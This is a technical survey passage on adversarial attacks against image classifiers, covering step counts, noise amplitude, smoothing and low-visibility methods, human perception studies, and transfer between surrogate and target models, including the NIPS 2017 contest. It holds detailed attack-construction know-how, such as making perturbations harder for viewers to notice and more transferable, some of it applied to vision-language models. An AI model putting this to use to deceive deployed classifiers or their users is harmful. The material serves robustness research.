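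Successive gradients can also agree much more than they did for BIM on ImageNet. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between successive PGD gradients for two adversarially trained models on small pictures of clothing. Early in the attack, it averaged 0.758 for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The average for the ε = 0.2 model rose later in the attack.

The two cosine similarities describe gradients, while c describes their signs. If the entries of two gradients follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, their signs have correlation (2/π) arcsin ρ. Under that assumption, the sign correlations are about 0.55 and 0.13. These values apply only to neighbouring steps near the start, so they cannot simply replace c in the formula.

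The example value of c = 0.2 lies within the range of these results but is not typical of networks in general. Low agreement does not indicate a weak model. At a budget of 0.2, Durgule's model with the lower initial similarity kept 68.24% accuracy, while the other kept 8.35%.

### Three ways of adding steps

Taking more steps can have three different effects on the amplitude. Suppose ε = 16 and each pixel has a probability of 0.75 of moving in its preferred direction at each step, independently of the other steps. The correlation c is then 0.25. If the attacks start from the original image and no pixel is near 0 or 255, the RMS changes are as follows.

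| Way of adding steps | 10 steps allowed | 100 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the budget, α = ε/T | 9.1 levels | 8.1 levels |
| Keep α fixed at 1 level | 5.7 levels | 15.5 levels |
| Keep α fixed at 1 level, but stop at the first success, here step 4 | 2.6 levels | 2.6 levels |

**Dividing the budget** equally among the steps (α = ε/T) leaves no spare distance, so extra steps allow more cancellation but no more movement. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports a similar problem with some standard step sizes for PGD, which left the noise well short of the intended budget. A rough calculation in that paper gives a step size on the order of ε/√T. For ε = 16 and T = 10, that is about 5 levels, compared with 1.6 for ε/T. The calculation assumes that the gradients at different steps are independent, which the paper notes is almost certainly false.

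Keeping α fixed lets the noise grow until clipping stops it. In the example, two thirds of the pixel values are at their limits after 100 steps. The noise is then much closer to FGSM's in amplitude, although its pattern of signs may be quite different. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the usual picture of PGD, in which it follows a path along the boundary of the allowed region.

The amplitude of the noise grows with the number of steps even if the signs of successive steps are unrelated. If each step moves a pixel value one level up or down at random with equal probability, the RMS change is 4.5 levels after 20 steps and 8.5 after 100, and it eventually settles at about 9.5. BIM with a fixed step size can therefore produce faint noise in a short run and strong noise in a long one, against the same model and with the same ε.

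Stopping an attack at its first success makes the number of steps depend on the image. After k steps from the original image, no pixel can have changed by more than kα, so an image misclassified early receives only faint noise. Raising the maximum number of steps adds noise only to images that have not yet been misclassified. In the contest report by Kurakin and colleagues, Sangxia Huang, whose entry placed second in both attack tracks, notes that non-targeted attacks on undefended networks typically succeeded in three or four rounds and that attacks on adversarially trained networks took longer.

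If an attack starts at a random point, the noise is not faint even when the attack stops early. A uniform random start has an RMS change of ε/√3 before the first gradient step, or 9.2 levels for ε = 16. Durgule's undefended model typically failed after the first PGD update. With the budget of 0.1 used there, the random start alone had an RMS change of about 14.7 levels before clipping to valid values. Most of the visible noise in such an image would come from the random start rather than the gradient.

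An attack can also shorten its steps as it approaches the class boundary. *Adaptive Gradient for Adversarial Perturbations Generation* (2019) reports that this kept attacked pictures closer to their originals, as measured by cosine similarity, than BIM or the momentum attack did. Once minimum-norm attacks fool the classifier, they use their remaining steps to shrink the noise.

### The observation that iterative noise is finer

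In their comparison at ε = 32, Kurakin and colleagues noted that iterative methods do not always end at the edge of the budget. This is unsurprising, because they used steps of one level and their rule gives 36 steps at this budget. A pixel value must move in the same direction in at least 34 of those steps to reach its limit of 32 levels by the end. If a coin toss decided the direction of each step, the RMS change would be only 6 levels, less than a fifth of FGSM's.

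A difference in amplitude of that size could by itself explain why FGSM destroyed pictures at large budgets while BIM left their content recognisable, even if BIM's noise was no smoother. The comparison also cannot show what a longer run would look like, because several hundred steps of one level each could have used much more of the budget.

The researchers kept ε at 16 or below in all their further experiments because people see such perturbations only as slight noise, if they notice them at all, and because the attacks already cause many errors within this range. Perturbations within this limit can still differ greatly in amplitude. At ε = 16, FGSM has an RMS change of up to 16 levels, while the researchers' 20-step version of BIM would have an RMS change of about 4.5 if the sign of each step were random. Pictures from two attacks with the same ε therefore may not look equally noisy.

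### Do more steps make the noise smoother?

One reason to expect some smoothing is that the sign operation replaces gradual differences with sudden jumps. Suppose the gradient along a row of eight pixels is proportional to 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7. Only 0.1% of its energy is in the four fastest waves. Taking the signs gives four increases followed by four decreases, as in the first row of the table of patterns, and raises that share to 8%. Maiya and colleagues mention the same effect in their L∞ attacks, where the sign operation moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies.

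Taking several steps could partly restore the gradual differences. If the gradient changes sign more often at pixels where it is weak than at pixels where it is strong, more of the changes to the weak-gradient pixels cancel out. The total change in the middle of the row would then be smaller than at its ends, as in the original gradient.

A second reason follows from the formula for the amplitude, which can also be written as

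RMS² = ε² (c + (1 − c)/T)

The term c comes from the part of the pattern that persists from step to step, and (1 − c)/T comes from the part that keeps changing. When c = 0.2, the changing part contributes 80% of the energy with one step, 29% with ten and 4% with 100. As T grows, the noise will become smoother if the persistent part is smoother than the changing part, and rougher if the persistent part consists mainly of fine texture. The formula does not show which is true, because it contains no information about how neighbouring pixels are related.

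A direct test would compute the noise for the same images and the same network at different numbers of steps, such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 and 100, starting from the original image. It would then compare the share of the noise's energy at high frequencies, or its total variation divided by the RMS change. The test should cover both α = ε/T and a fixed α. No such test appears to have been published.

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) comes close in method because it splits the noise from FGSM and PGD into frequency bands. But comparing those two attacks does not isolate the effect of the number of steps, because PGD usually also starts from a different point and fills a different share of the budget. A random start alone would add independent noise with half of its energy at high frequencies.

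Looking at the pictures is not enough to determine which frequencies the noise contains. *Guessing Smart* (2018) observes that typical adversarial examples from most existing methods contain high-frequency noise. In the contest report, Kurakin and colleagues agree that the noise from many methods looks high-frequency to people, but suggest this may be because people notice the high-frequency part more. They add that blurring the noise often reveals significant low-frequency components.

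That remark is a useful warning against judging the spectrum by eye, but it is weak evidence that the noise is smooth, because completely random noise also has low-frequency components. If every pixel changes independently by +8 or −8, averaging over blocks of 16 pixels still leaves changes with an RMS of 2 levels. Showing that attack noise is smooth would require finding more low-frequency energy in it than in random noise of the same amplitude. The remark also covers many methods together and does not compare numbers of steps.

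Attacks can succeed at more than one frequency. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested PGD on vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, using 400 samples and a budget of 8/255. The attack was highly effective whether it used all frequencies, only low ones or only high ones. Extra steps can therefore make an attack stronger without making its noise smoother or rougher.

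### The effect of the dataset and of adversarial training

An attack follows the model's gradient, so its noise tends to contain the frequencies the model is sensitive to. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) averaged the spectra of about 2,000 PGD perturbations with a budget of 8/255. The noise was more concentrated in low frequencies when the model took more of its information from them.

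Maiya and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained models on three datasets. They computed the gradient of the highest logit with respect to the perturbation during a PGD attack, applied the DCT to it, and averaged the result over each validation set.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mainly higher frequencies | Shifts toward lower frequencies |
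| Tiny ImageNet | Already low to middle frequencies | More concentrated there |
| ImageNet | Already low to middle frequencies | More concentrated there |

They found similar behaviour with other architectures, other image sizes and an L2 attack. The spectra are of gradients, and the sign operation makes the final L∞ noise somewhat rougher than the gradients. Attacks restricted to single frequencies on CIFAR-10 were consistent with the spectra, since high-frequency attacks worked best on the ordinary model and low-frequency attacks on the adversarially trained one.

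Another of their experiments suggests why the datasets differ. They removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training pictures and tested the models on normal pictures. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. The ImageNet model evidently depends far more on coarse structure, which would help explain why its gradient is also coarser.

Whether adversarial training pushes the noise toward low frequencies depends on the data. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) tested this by reversing the frequency content of CIFAR-10, so that information normally found at low frequencies moved to high ones. During adversarial training, the noise had a substantial low-frequency part on the original pictures, but on the reversed pictures it stayed at high frequencies throughout, with almost no low-frequency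 part. The noise moved with the features that distinguish the classes.

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) tracked perturbations over the course of a network's training. They were mostly low-frequency at first, then moved toward higher frequencies and smaller norms as training continued. Noise can therefore change from coarse to fine because the model has been trained for longer, even if the attack stays the same.

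On ordinary photographs, noise computed on an adversarially trained network usually looks coarser, and its patches often follow the outlines and parts of the object. A spectrum can confirm the coarseness but not the resemblance to the object, because it shows how much energy the noise has at each frequency, not where in the picture the pattern lies. Total variation has the same limitation. Measuring the resemblance would require comparing the noise with the picture, for example by checking how much of the noise's energy falls on the object or along its edges.

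It is easy to mistake the effect of the model for that of the number of steps. Adversarially trained models are harder to fool, so attackers often use more steps against them, while many illustrations of FGSM use ordinary models. If a 100-step attack on a robust model gives a coarse pattern and FGSM on an ordinary model gives a grainy one, the difference could come from the model or the number of steps. Running both attacks on both models, with the same starting point and the same ε, would separate the two effects.

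## Making the noise smooth or hard to see by design

An attacker can make the noise smooth without relying on extra steps by penalising roughness, filtering every step or searching only among smooth patterns. Making the noise hard to see is more difficult, because the attack needs a formula to estimate how visible the noise is to a person.

### Blurring the perturbation

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, in *SmoothFool*, measure the roughness of a perturbation δ by how much a blur changes it:

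Ω(δ) = ‖δ − h ∗ δ‖₂²

Here h ∗ δ is δ after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel. Dividing Ω by ‖δ‖₂² removes the effect of amplitude. The ratio would be about 76% for noise in which every pixel changes independently, and zero for a constant shift of the whole picture.

The obvious attack maximises J − λΩ, with a weight λ that sets the price of roughness. Dabouei and colleagues built such an attack for comparison, but their own method instead repeats DeepFool, the minimum-norm attack, and blurs the direction it finds:

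1. Run DeepFool from the current image x to find a nearby misclassified image x_p.
2. Compute w, the gradient at x_p of the wrong class's logit minus the original class's logit. This is the direction that crosses the class boundary most directly.
3. Blur w to get a smooth direction w̃.
4. Treat the boundary as flat and move along w̃ until reaching it, which takes the step r = [w · (x_p − x) / (w · w̃)] w̃.
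5. Bring the pixels back into the valid range.
6. Repeat until the label changes.

Ordinary clipping in the fifth instruction would limit each pixel separately and leave sharp edges in the noise. SmoothFool blurs the correction too, which spreads it across neighbouring pixels.

A smooth perturbation has to be larger to cross the boundary. Suppose w is (3, −1, 3, −1) for four neighbouring pixels, and a strong blur turns it into (1, 1, 1, 1). To change the difference between the logits by 8, an attacker following w needs the perturbation (1.2, −0.4, 1.2, −0.4), which has an L2 norm of 1.8. An attacker following the blurred direction needs (2, 2, 2, 2), which has a norm of 4.

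The table gives the results for VGG16, an ImageNet network. SmoothFool uses a blur two pixels wide, and the colour-shift attack tries up to 100 random changes of hue and saturation.

| Attack | Images fooled | Roughness ÷ energy | Mean L2 norm | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | over 99.9% | 87% | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Roughness penalty | 57.8% | 36% | 4.90 | 24.5 |
| Colour shift | 91.1% | 24% | 7.71 (in hue–saturation values) | 0.19 |
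| SmoothFool | over 99.9% | 5% | 0.58 | about 0.6 |

DeepFool's noise was rougher than independent random noise. SmoothFool removed most of that roughness without lowering the success rate, and took modestly longer. It also made the perturbations larger, and this increase varied much more than the increase in time. The SmoothFool paper's text gives their size as 1.8 times that of DeepFool's, but its results show a factor of 2.0 to 2.3 on ImageNet and about 8 on CIFAR-10.

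The attack begins to fail as the blur gets wider, but on CIFAR-10 it still fooled the networks on at least half the images when the blur was 33 pixels wide, about the width of the picture. At that width, the attack does little more than add a constant to each colour channel. Some classes are far more sensitive to this than others. With a blur of 100 pixels, one network mislabelled 52% of birds but only 6.5% of automobiles.

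Rounding pixel values to whole levels can erase any faint perturbation, and it makes smooth ones that survive rougher. SmoothFool's noise on VGG16 has a typical RMS change of about 0.4 levels, and where the change exceeds half a level, rounding turns it into a flat patch with a sharp border. Papers that report smoothness should therefore compute it on the saved file.

### Smoothing along the picture's own edges

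A Gaussian blur takes no account of the picture underneath. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, let the noise jump where the picture jumps and keep it smooth where the picture is smooth. They give each pair of neighbouring pixels i and j a weight w_ij, which is large if the two have similar colours and close to zero across an edge. From a raw perturbation z they compute the smoothed perturbation r that minimises

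(α/2) Σ w_ij ‖r_i − r_j‖² + (1 − α) ‖r − z‖²

This formula leaves out a scaling of r by the total weight at each pixel. The first term penalises differences between similar neighbours, and the second keeps r close to z. With α = 0 nothing changes, and the smoothing gets stronger as α approaches 1. They used α = 0.997 on ImageNet.

In a row of eight pixels, four dark and four bright, the raw noise might be 4, 0, 4, 0, −4, 0, −4, 0. If the weight across the edge is zero, the strongest smoothing gives 2, 2, 2, 2, −2, −2, −2, −2. A plain three-pixel average would leave 0 and −1.3 at the two pixels beside the edge, weakening the noise where it is hardest to see.

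The result depended heavily on the attack that received the smoothing. In non-targeted attacks on ImageNet, the success rates and mean L2 norms were:

| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v3, adversarially trained with one step |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with L2 steps | 100%, 1.80 | 100%, 3.89 |
| The same, smoothed | 96%, 2.10 | 69%, 7.86 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99%, 4.91 | 95%, 6.43 |
| The same, smoothed | 99%, 3.00 | 75%, 6.22 |

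On the ordinary network, smoothing shortened the Carlini–Wagner perturbations by 39%. This surprised the researchers, since an extra constraint should make the best perturbation longer. Most likely, their plain Carlini–Wagner run was far from finished. Plain PGD found perturbations less than half as long, and a much longer Carlini–Wagner run by Rony and colleagues found perturbations with an average length of 0.47 on ImageNet. The PGD results are a better measure of the effect of smoothing, although that version smooths only the gradient, a method the researchers call quick and dirty. On the adversarially trained network, smoothing lowered the success rate of both attacks by at least 20 percentage points.

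The method's developers magnified the local contrast of single pictures and found that the smoothed Carlini–Wagner noise remained invisible while other attacks' noise appeared. This is a demanding test of grain, but they judged the pictures themselves. The method also works less well on some pictures. One was flat along its stripes, which left the attack few permitted patterns, and it needed one of its largest perturbations.

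### Keeping only the low frequencies

Another way to guarantee smoothness is to remove the fast waves altogether. With the DCT, the filter is

δ_low = DCT⁻¹(M · DCT(δ))

where M is 1 for the frequencies the attacker keeps and 0 for the rest. Keeping the lowest eighth in each direction of a 224×224 picture leaves 2,352 adjustable numbers in place of 150,528. The attacker has to filter after taking the sign, which would otherwise put high frequencies back, or adjust the 2,352 wave weights directly.

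Having fewer numbers to adjust helps most when the attacker has no gradients. *Guessing Smart* tested targeted attacks on an ImageNet network that returned only its label, with a fixed limit on the L2 norm. Drawing the search's random directions from Perlin noise, a smooth pattern from computer graphics, raised the share of attacks that succeeded within 15,000 queries from 33% to 57% under the same L2 limit. A white-box attacker has less to gain, because the gradient already gives a good direction across all 150,528 input values.

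### Replacing the sign

The sign function moves a pixel with a tiny derivative as far as one with a large derivative. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on whether FGSM is optimal, divide the gradient g by its mean absolute value instead:

δ_{t+1} = Clip(δ_t + α · g / mean|g|)

Pixels still move by α on average in each step. For gradients of 7, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5 and −7 along a row, with α = 1.6 levels, taking the sign gives four changes of +1.6 followed by four of −1.6. Rescaling the gradient gives changes of 2.8, 2.0, 1.2, 0.4, −0.4, −1.2, −2.0 and −2.8, which vary along the row as gradually as the gradient does.

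In targeted attacks on ImageNet networks, this raised the average white-box success rate to 96.2%, five points above BIM's. The mean change per pixel was 3.8 levels, slightly more than BIM's and less than half the momentum attack's.

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, instead rescale the gradient so that each step has the same L2 norm as a sign step:

step = α · (‖sign(g)‖₂ / ‖g‖₂) · g

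Their argument concerns the angle θ between the gradient g and its sign, where cos θ = ‖g‖₁/(√n ‖g‖₂) for n pixel values. If the entries of g are normally distributed, cos θ is about 0.8. A step along the rescaled gradient would then raise the loss about 25% more than a sign step of the same L2 norm, as long as the loss is nearly linear and no pixel reaches its limit. The argument fails for a single step of size ε, where FGSM is already the best choice if the loss is linear. Replacing the sign therefore makes sense mainly for many-step attacks, whose steps can be smaller than ε.

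Non-targeted white-box success was at least 99% with and without the sign of the gradient in nearly all of their ten-step tests, so those tests could hardly show any gain or loss in strength. The gains they report are in transfer to other models. Rescaling the gradient also doesn't necessarily make the noise fainter. Their second version uses a larger scale factor, and on normally distributed gradients its steps would be about 1.7 times as long before clipping.

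### Changing the distance

The choice of norm also affects how smooth and how sparse the noise is. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied p from 1 to 2 in the norm (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p) on nine architectures and four datasets. For each p, they set the budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its clean value. Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4, while the noise stayed concentrated on relatively few pixels up to about 1.5. They therefore recommend values of p between 1.3 and 1.5.

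The smoothness scores add up how much blurs and similar filters change the noise, without dividing by its amplitude, so fainter noise scores as smoother. An attack with p near 2 should need a smaller L2 norm to do the same damage, so part of the reported gain in smoothness may be due to fainter noise.

A perceptual distance drops pixel norms altogether. The best-known one, LPIPS, passes both pictures through a trained network and measures the distance between the activations φ:

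d(x, x + δ) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂

The attack then maximises the loss subject to d ≤ b, for some bound b. No simple clipping rule enforces this limit, so the attack needs extra passes through the second network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a viewing study of seven kinds of attack at three bounds each, in which LPIPS tracked visibility well. But φ is also a neural network, so a strong optimiser may find changes that people see but φ does not detect. Such an attack is also awkward to compare with an L∞ attack because, as appliedAI's *perceptual metrics* points out, the two have no common measure of size.

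An attacker can measure colour changes in CIELAB, a standard colour space with one coordinate for lightness and two for hue and saturation, in which equal distances are meant to correspond to roughly equal visible differences. Replacing ‖δ‖₂² in the Carlini–Wagner sum with the squared CIELAB distance would steer the attack toward colour changes that people barely notice. Allowing large colour changes takes less computation but is more likely to make the image look unnatural. Dabouei and colleagues note that the random colour-shift attack often produces blue apples and red lemons.

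*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested large but plausible changes on people. 598 online workers saw an attacked picture and its original together for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the recoloured picture 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3%, while guessing would give 50%. Each attack received at least 6,000 judgements, so chance would rarely move these figures by more than about 1.3 points. Viewers could therefore spot both changes slightly more often than by guessing.

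### What viewers notice

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran one of the larger tests of ordinary L∞ noise. Each of 330 people judged ten bird photographs of 224×224 pixels in five versions: clean, and attacked with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. Viewers almost always missed the 1-level changes, but recognised the attack more than half the time at 4 levels and over 80% of the time at 8. Four fifths of the pictures were attacked, so someone who always answered "perturbed" would have scored well, but the misses at 1 level show that few people did this. Viewers had seen examples of the noise beforehand, so an unsuspecting person would probably notice less.

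Other studies found very different rates at the same budgets. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) showed ten groups of viewers 25 clean pictures and 25 attacked with M-Attack-V2, a method aimed at vision-language models. Viewers marked 42% of the attacked pictures as perturbed at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), viewers did no better than chance on faces at ε = 4, although most of Redgrave and Czajka's viewers recognised the noise on birds at that budget. The noise on the faces protects photographs from image generators and isn't meant to fool a classifier. These results show that ε alone cannot predict visibility, but the pictures, attacks and instructions all differ between the studies, so they don't show which difference matters most.

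The second part of the M-Attack-V2 study supports this more directly because it compared attacks at a single budget, ε = 16. Ten people saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These percentages rank the attacks but are not detection rates, because every picture was attacked and picking 20 of 40 fixed the average at 50%. Even so, attacks with the same L∞ limit clearly differed in how visible they were.

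*How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) comes closest to testing low-frequency noise on viewers. Its survey of 127 people used a budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels. SimBA, a random search that changes one pixel at a time, produced pictures that more than half of the participants called "very much visible". Pictures from SimBA-DCT, which changes one cosine wave at a time, had scores very similar to unaltered pictures. Both use the same search method, so the pattern of the noise probably explains the difference in scores, although the final amplitudes may also have differed.

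Optimising directly for low visibility can have an even larger effect. *IAP* (2025) concerns patches, which change only one region of the picture. Its 28 viewers, all with a machine-learning background, identified the attacked picture in 94.5% of pairs when the patch was ordinary and in 4.2% when the attack had placed and shaped the patch to be hard to see.

These comparisons vary the attack, the budget or the pictures, but not the number of steps. A direct test would show people the same pictures attacked by the same method with 1, 10 and 100 steps. *SCOOTER* (2025) has a suitable design. Its participants see both real and attacked pictures, rate how modified each one looks instead of answering yes or no, and must pass six attention checks.

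### L∞ and L2 as stand-ins for visibility

If people judged changes by the L2 norm, every pattern of noise would become visible at the same L2 norm. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested this kind of prediction for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms by letting participants strengthen a perturbation along a fixed direction until they could just notice it. For all three norms, the value at that point differed between directions. Counting changed pixels also failed, because patterns covering very different numbers of pixels each had their own threshold. Structural similarity and distances between deep-network features didn't match participants' judgments either. This is at odds with the good result for LPIPS a year later, though a distance can rank typical attacks fairly well and still fail on directions chosen to test it.

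Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) also conclude, in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, that pixel norms do not correlate with human judgement. They published viewers' scores for attacked pictures so that others can test alternatives to these norms. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* found that the visibility of noise on attacked faces does not grow in proportion to its L2 norm.

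A norm is still useful as a limit for one attack on one set of pictures, since raising ε made the noise easier to spot in both studies that varied it over the same pictures or attack. It is a poor guide to which of two attacks makes noise that is easier to see. Moving a detailed photograph one pixel to the left produces a change with a large L2 norm, but hardly anyone would notice it. People see a single white dot on a dark sky at once, even though the L2 norm of that change is small.

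Noise that is hard to see can still affect people. Google DeepMind (2024) showed volunteers pairs of attacked pictures with changes of 2 to 16 levels and asked, for example, which was more cat-like. More than half the time, they chose the picture that the attack had pushed toward "cat", even when neither looked like a cat.

### Why larger smooth noise can be easier or harder to see

The eye is most sensitive to patterns of roughly 2 to 5 light–dark cycles per degree of vision, and less sensitive to finer or coarser ones. On an ordinary monitor viewed from 60 cm, one degree covers about 40 pixels. Noise that alternates from pixel to pixel therefore has 20 cycles per degree, which is hard to see at low contrast. A moderate blur that stretches each cycle to 10 pixels lowers this to 4 cycles per degree, within the most sensitive range. Only a much stronger blur, with cycles of about 200 pixels,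 makes the noise too coarse to see easily. Smoothing can therefore make noise more visible before it makes it less visible, even at a constant amplitude. Enlarging a 32×32 picture to fill the screen changes all of these figures, so a result on CIFAR-10 may not hold for ImageNet.

How visible the noise is depends on the picture as well as the noise itself. Fine-grained noise is hard to see on grass, fur or gravel, which already contain similar variation, but easy to see on a clear sky or a plain wall. A smooth change of 10 levels may look like a stain or a colour cast on a face or a white wall, but in a landscape it can pass for a shadow or uneven light, which Dabouei and colleagues count as one of the advantages of smooth noise. Viewers then see the change but have no reason to suspect an attack, so asking them "Is this picture perturbed?" and asking them "Can you see a difference?" may give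 opposite results for the same noise.

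## How the number of steps changes transfer and survival of printing

Extra steps cannot weaken an attack on the model that supplies the gradients if the attack keeps the best image it finds, but they can weaken it on other models. In several ImageNet experiments, going from one step to ten raised an attack's success on the model that supplied the gradients to nearly 100% but lowered its success on most others. The noise from a one-step attack also survives printing and photographing more often than the noise from a multi-step attack.

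### Fitting one model too closely

Suppose a perturbation changes a single pixel value by δ, between −1 and 1, and the surrogate and the target have these margins:

m_surrogate(δ) = 0.1 − δ + 2δ²

m_target(δ) = 0.5 − δ

At δ = 0 both margins have a slope of −1, so both models' gradients give the same direction for moving the pixel. Only the surrogate's margin has the term 2δ². FGSM moves to δ = 1 in one step. The surrogate's margin there is 1.1, so the attack fails on the model that supplied the gradient, but it succeeds on the target, whose margin is −0.5.

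BIM with ten steps of 0.1 follows the surrogate's curve, moves back and forth around the curve's lowest point at 0.25, and ends at δ = 0.2. The surrogate's margin there is −0.02 and the target's is 0.3, so this attack fools only the surrogate. BIM used a detail of the surrogate's curve that the target's curve lacks, and it also moved the pixel only a fifth as far as FGSM did. Either difference can reduce transfer, and an experiment that fixes only ε doesn't separate their effects.

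### From 1 step to 20

Dong and colleagues ran non-targeted attacks at ε = 16 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same design. Both divided the budget equally among the steps (α = ε/T). The table gives success rates in per cent for perturbations computed on Inception v3. The transfer columns average over three other ordinary networks (Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet).

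| Attack | Steps | White-box, Dong and colleagues | Transfer, Dong and colleagues | White-box, Yin and colleagues | Transfer, Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 72.3 | 26.6 | 72.2 | 32.0 |
| BIM | 10 | 100.0 | 19.6 | 100.0 | 23.8 |
| PGD | 10 | | | 99.8 | 16.0 |
| BIM with momentum | 10 | 100.0 | 44.1 | 100.0 | 49.6 |

BIM sometimes transfers better than FGSM. Each study computed perturbations on each of four ordinary networks and tested them on the other three, for a total of 12 pairs per study. BIM did better in two pairs in the first study and three in the second. From Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v3, for example, Yin and colleagues measured 46.1% for BIM and 37.6% for FGSM.

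PGD transferred worse than BIM in all 12 pairs, probably because its random start fills part of the budget with noise that doesn't mislead classifiers, and ten steps of 1.6 levels are too short to replace that noise. A random start is still useful for measuring a model's own robustness.

Both studies also varied the number of steps on Inception v3. Dong and colleagues found that BIM's transfer gradually fell between 1 and 10 steps, while the momentum version's stayed high. Yin and colleagues tested up to 20 steps and report that the momentum version's transfer also fell with more steps. But with one step the momentum attack is identical to FGSM, which fooled Inception v4 on 32.1% of images in their study. With ten steps the momentum attack reached 54.3%, so its transfer must rise over the first few steps before any decline.

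### Momentum

The momentum version of BIM is usually called MI-FGSM. It keeps a running total g of past gradients and works as follows:

1. Start from the original image with g₀ = 0, and set α = ε/T.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and divide it by its L1 norm.
3. Multiply the old total by a decay factor μ and add the new gradient.
4. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the sign of the total, and clip to valid pixels.
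5. Repeat from instruction 2 until T steps are complete.

In symbols, leaving out the clipping:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇J(x_t, y) / ‖∇J(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

The division in the second instruction matters because the gradient's size varies a good deal between steps, and one very large gradient could otherwise outweigh all the rest.

Suppose the rescaled gradient at one pixel is 5, 3, −2, 4 and −3 in five successive steps. BIM moves the pixel up, up, down, up and down, which leaves it one step above its original value. With μ = 1, the running totals are 5, 8, 6, 10 and 7, so the momentum attack moves it up all five times. The momentum attack still reverses direction if the gradient's sign stays reversed for long enough. If the gradients were 5, −2, −2 and −2, the total would turn negative at the fourth step and the attack would move the pixel down.

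Dong and colleagues tried decay factors from 0 to 2 with ten steps, and transfer peaked at about μ = 1, where all past gradients have equal weight. With μ = 0 the attack is BIM, which uses only the current gradient at each step. With μ = 2, the first gradient has a weight of 512 by the tenth step and the nine later ones have a combined weight of 511, so the attack largely keeps to FGSM's direction.

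They attribute this to a steadier direction, which moves the image past small regions where only the surrogate makes an error. They also mention a rival explanation, that momentum produces larger noise. In the five-step example, momentum moved the pixel five times as far as BIM did.

Noise amplitude can't fully explain the differences in transfer. FGSM's noise is larger than the momentum attack's, yet the momentum attack transferred on many more images, so the direction of its noise must be better. Amplitude is harder to rule out as the explanation for the difference between BIM and FGSM, because BIM's noise is much fainter than FGSM's. Rescaling the noise from all three attacks to the same L2 norm before testing it on other networks would give a fairer comparison.

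### Several surrogates at once

An attacker can also compute one perturbation on several networks together. Dong and colleagues took a weighted average of the networks' logits and attacked the result as if it were a single model:

z(x) = w₁z⁽¹⁾(x) + … + w_K z⁽ᴷ⁾(x)

They attacked three of their four ordinary networks in this way and tested the perturbations on the fourth, held-out network. Averaged over the four possible held-out networks, FGSM succeeded on 40.1% of images, BIM on 57.8% and BIM with momentum on 78.8%. BIM beat FGSM on every held-out network, so the extra steps helped transfer with three surrogates, although they had usually hurt it with one.

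Averaging logits worked better than averaging probabilities or losses. With momentum and Inception v3 held out, the three choices gave 87.9%, 83.3% and 81.9%.

Adversarially trained networks were harder to fool. With six surrogates, and 20 steps for the iterative attacks, the success rates on three held-out networks of this kind were 6% to 15% for FGSM, 10% to 19% for BIM and 23% to 40% for BIM with momentum. The ranking is the same as for ordinary networks, but BIM's extra steps add only about 3 or 4 points.

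### The NIPS 2017 contest

The contest at the NIPS 2017 conference tested transfer on a much larger scale. Kurakin and colleagues received 91 non-targeted attacks and 107 defences, and ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 new photographs they had kept secret. Attackers couldn't see or query the defences. For each batch of 100 photographs, the organisers drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels, and each attack had 500 seconds per batch. An attack's score was the share of all image–defence pairs in which the defence misclassified the image.

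| Entry | Score | Success against its hardest defence | Median seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st: momentum, ten steps, eight models | 0.782 | 13.6% | 423 |
| 2nd: random transformations, seven models | 0.777 | 34.1% | 421 |
| 3rd | 0.774 | 27.2% | 497 |
| 4th: a trained noise generator | 0.769 | 13.5% | 76 |
| 44th: the organisers' FGSM baseline | 0.346 | 1.7% | 17 |

Dong's team won with momentum (μ = 1) and a logit average of eight surrogate networks. Momentum and the use of several surrogates each raise transfer considerably, so the nine extra steps alone don't explain the gap between 0.346 and 0.782. Four of the eight networks were publicly available adversarially trained models, and many defenders built their entries on the same networks. According to Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, a report on the following year's contest, the winners chose their models mainly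 by how likely defenders were to use them. Part of the score therefore comes from attacks that were close to white-box.

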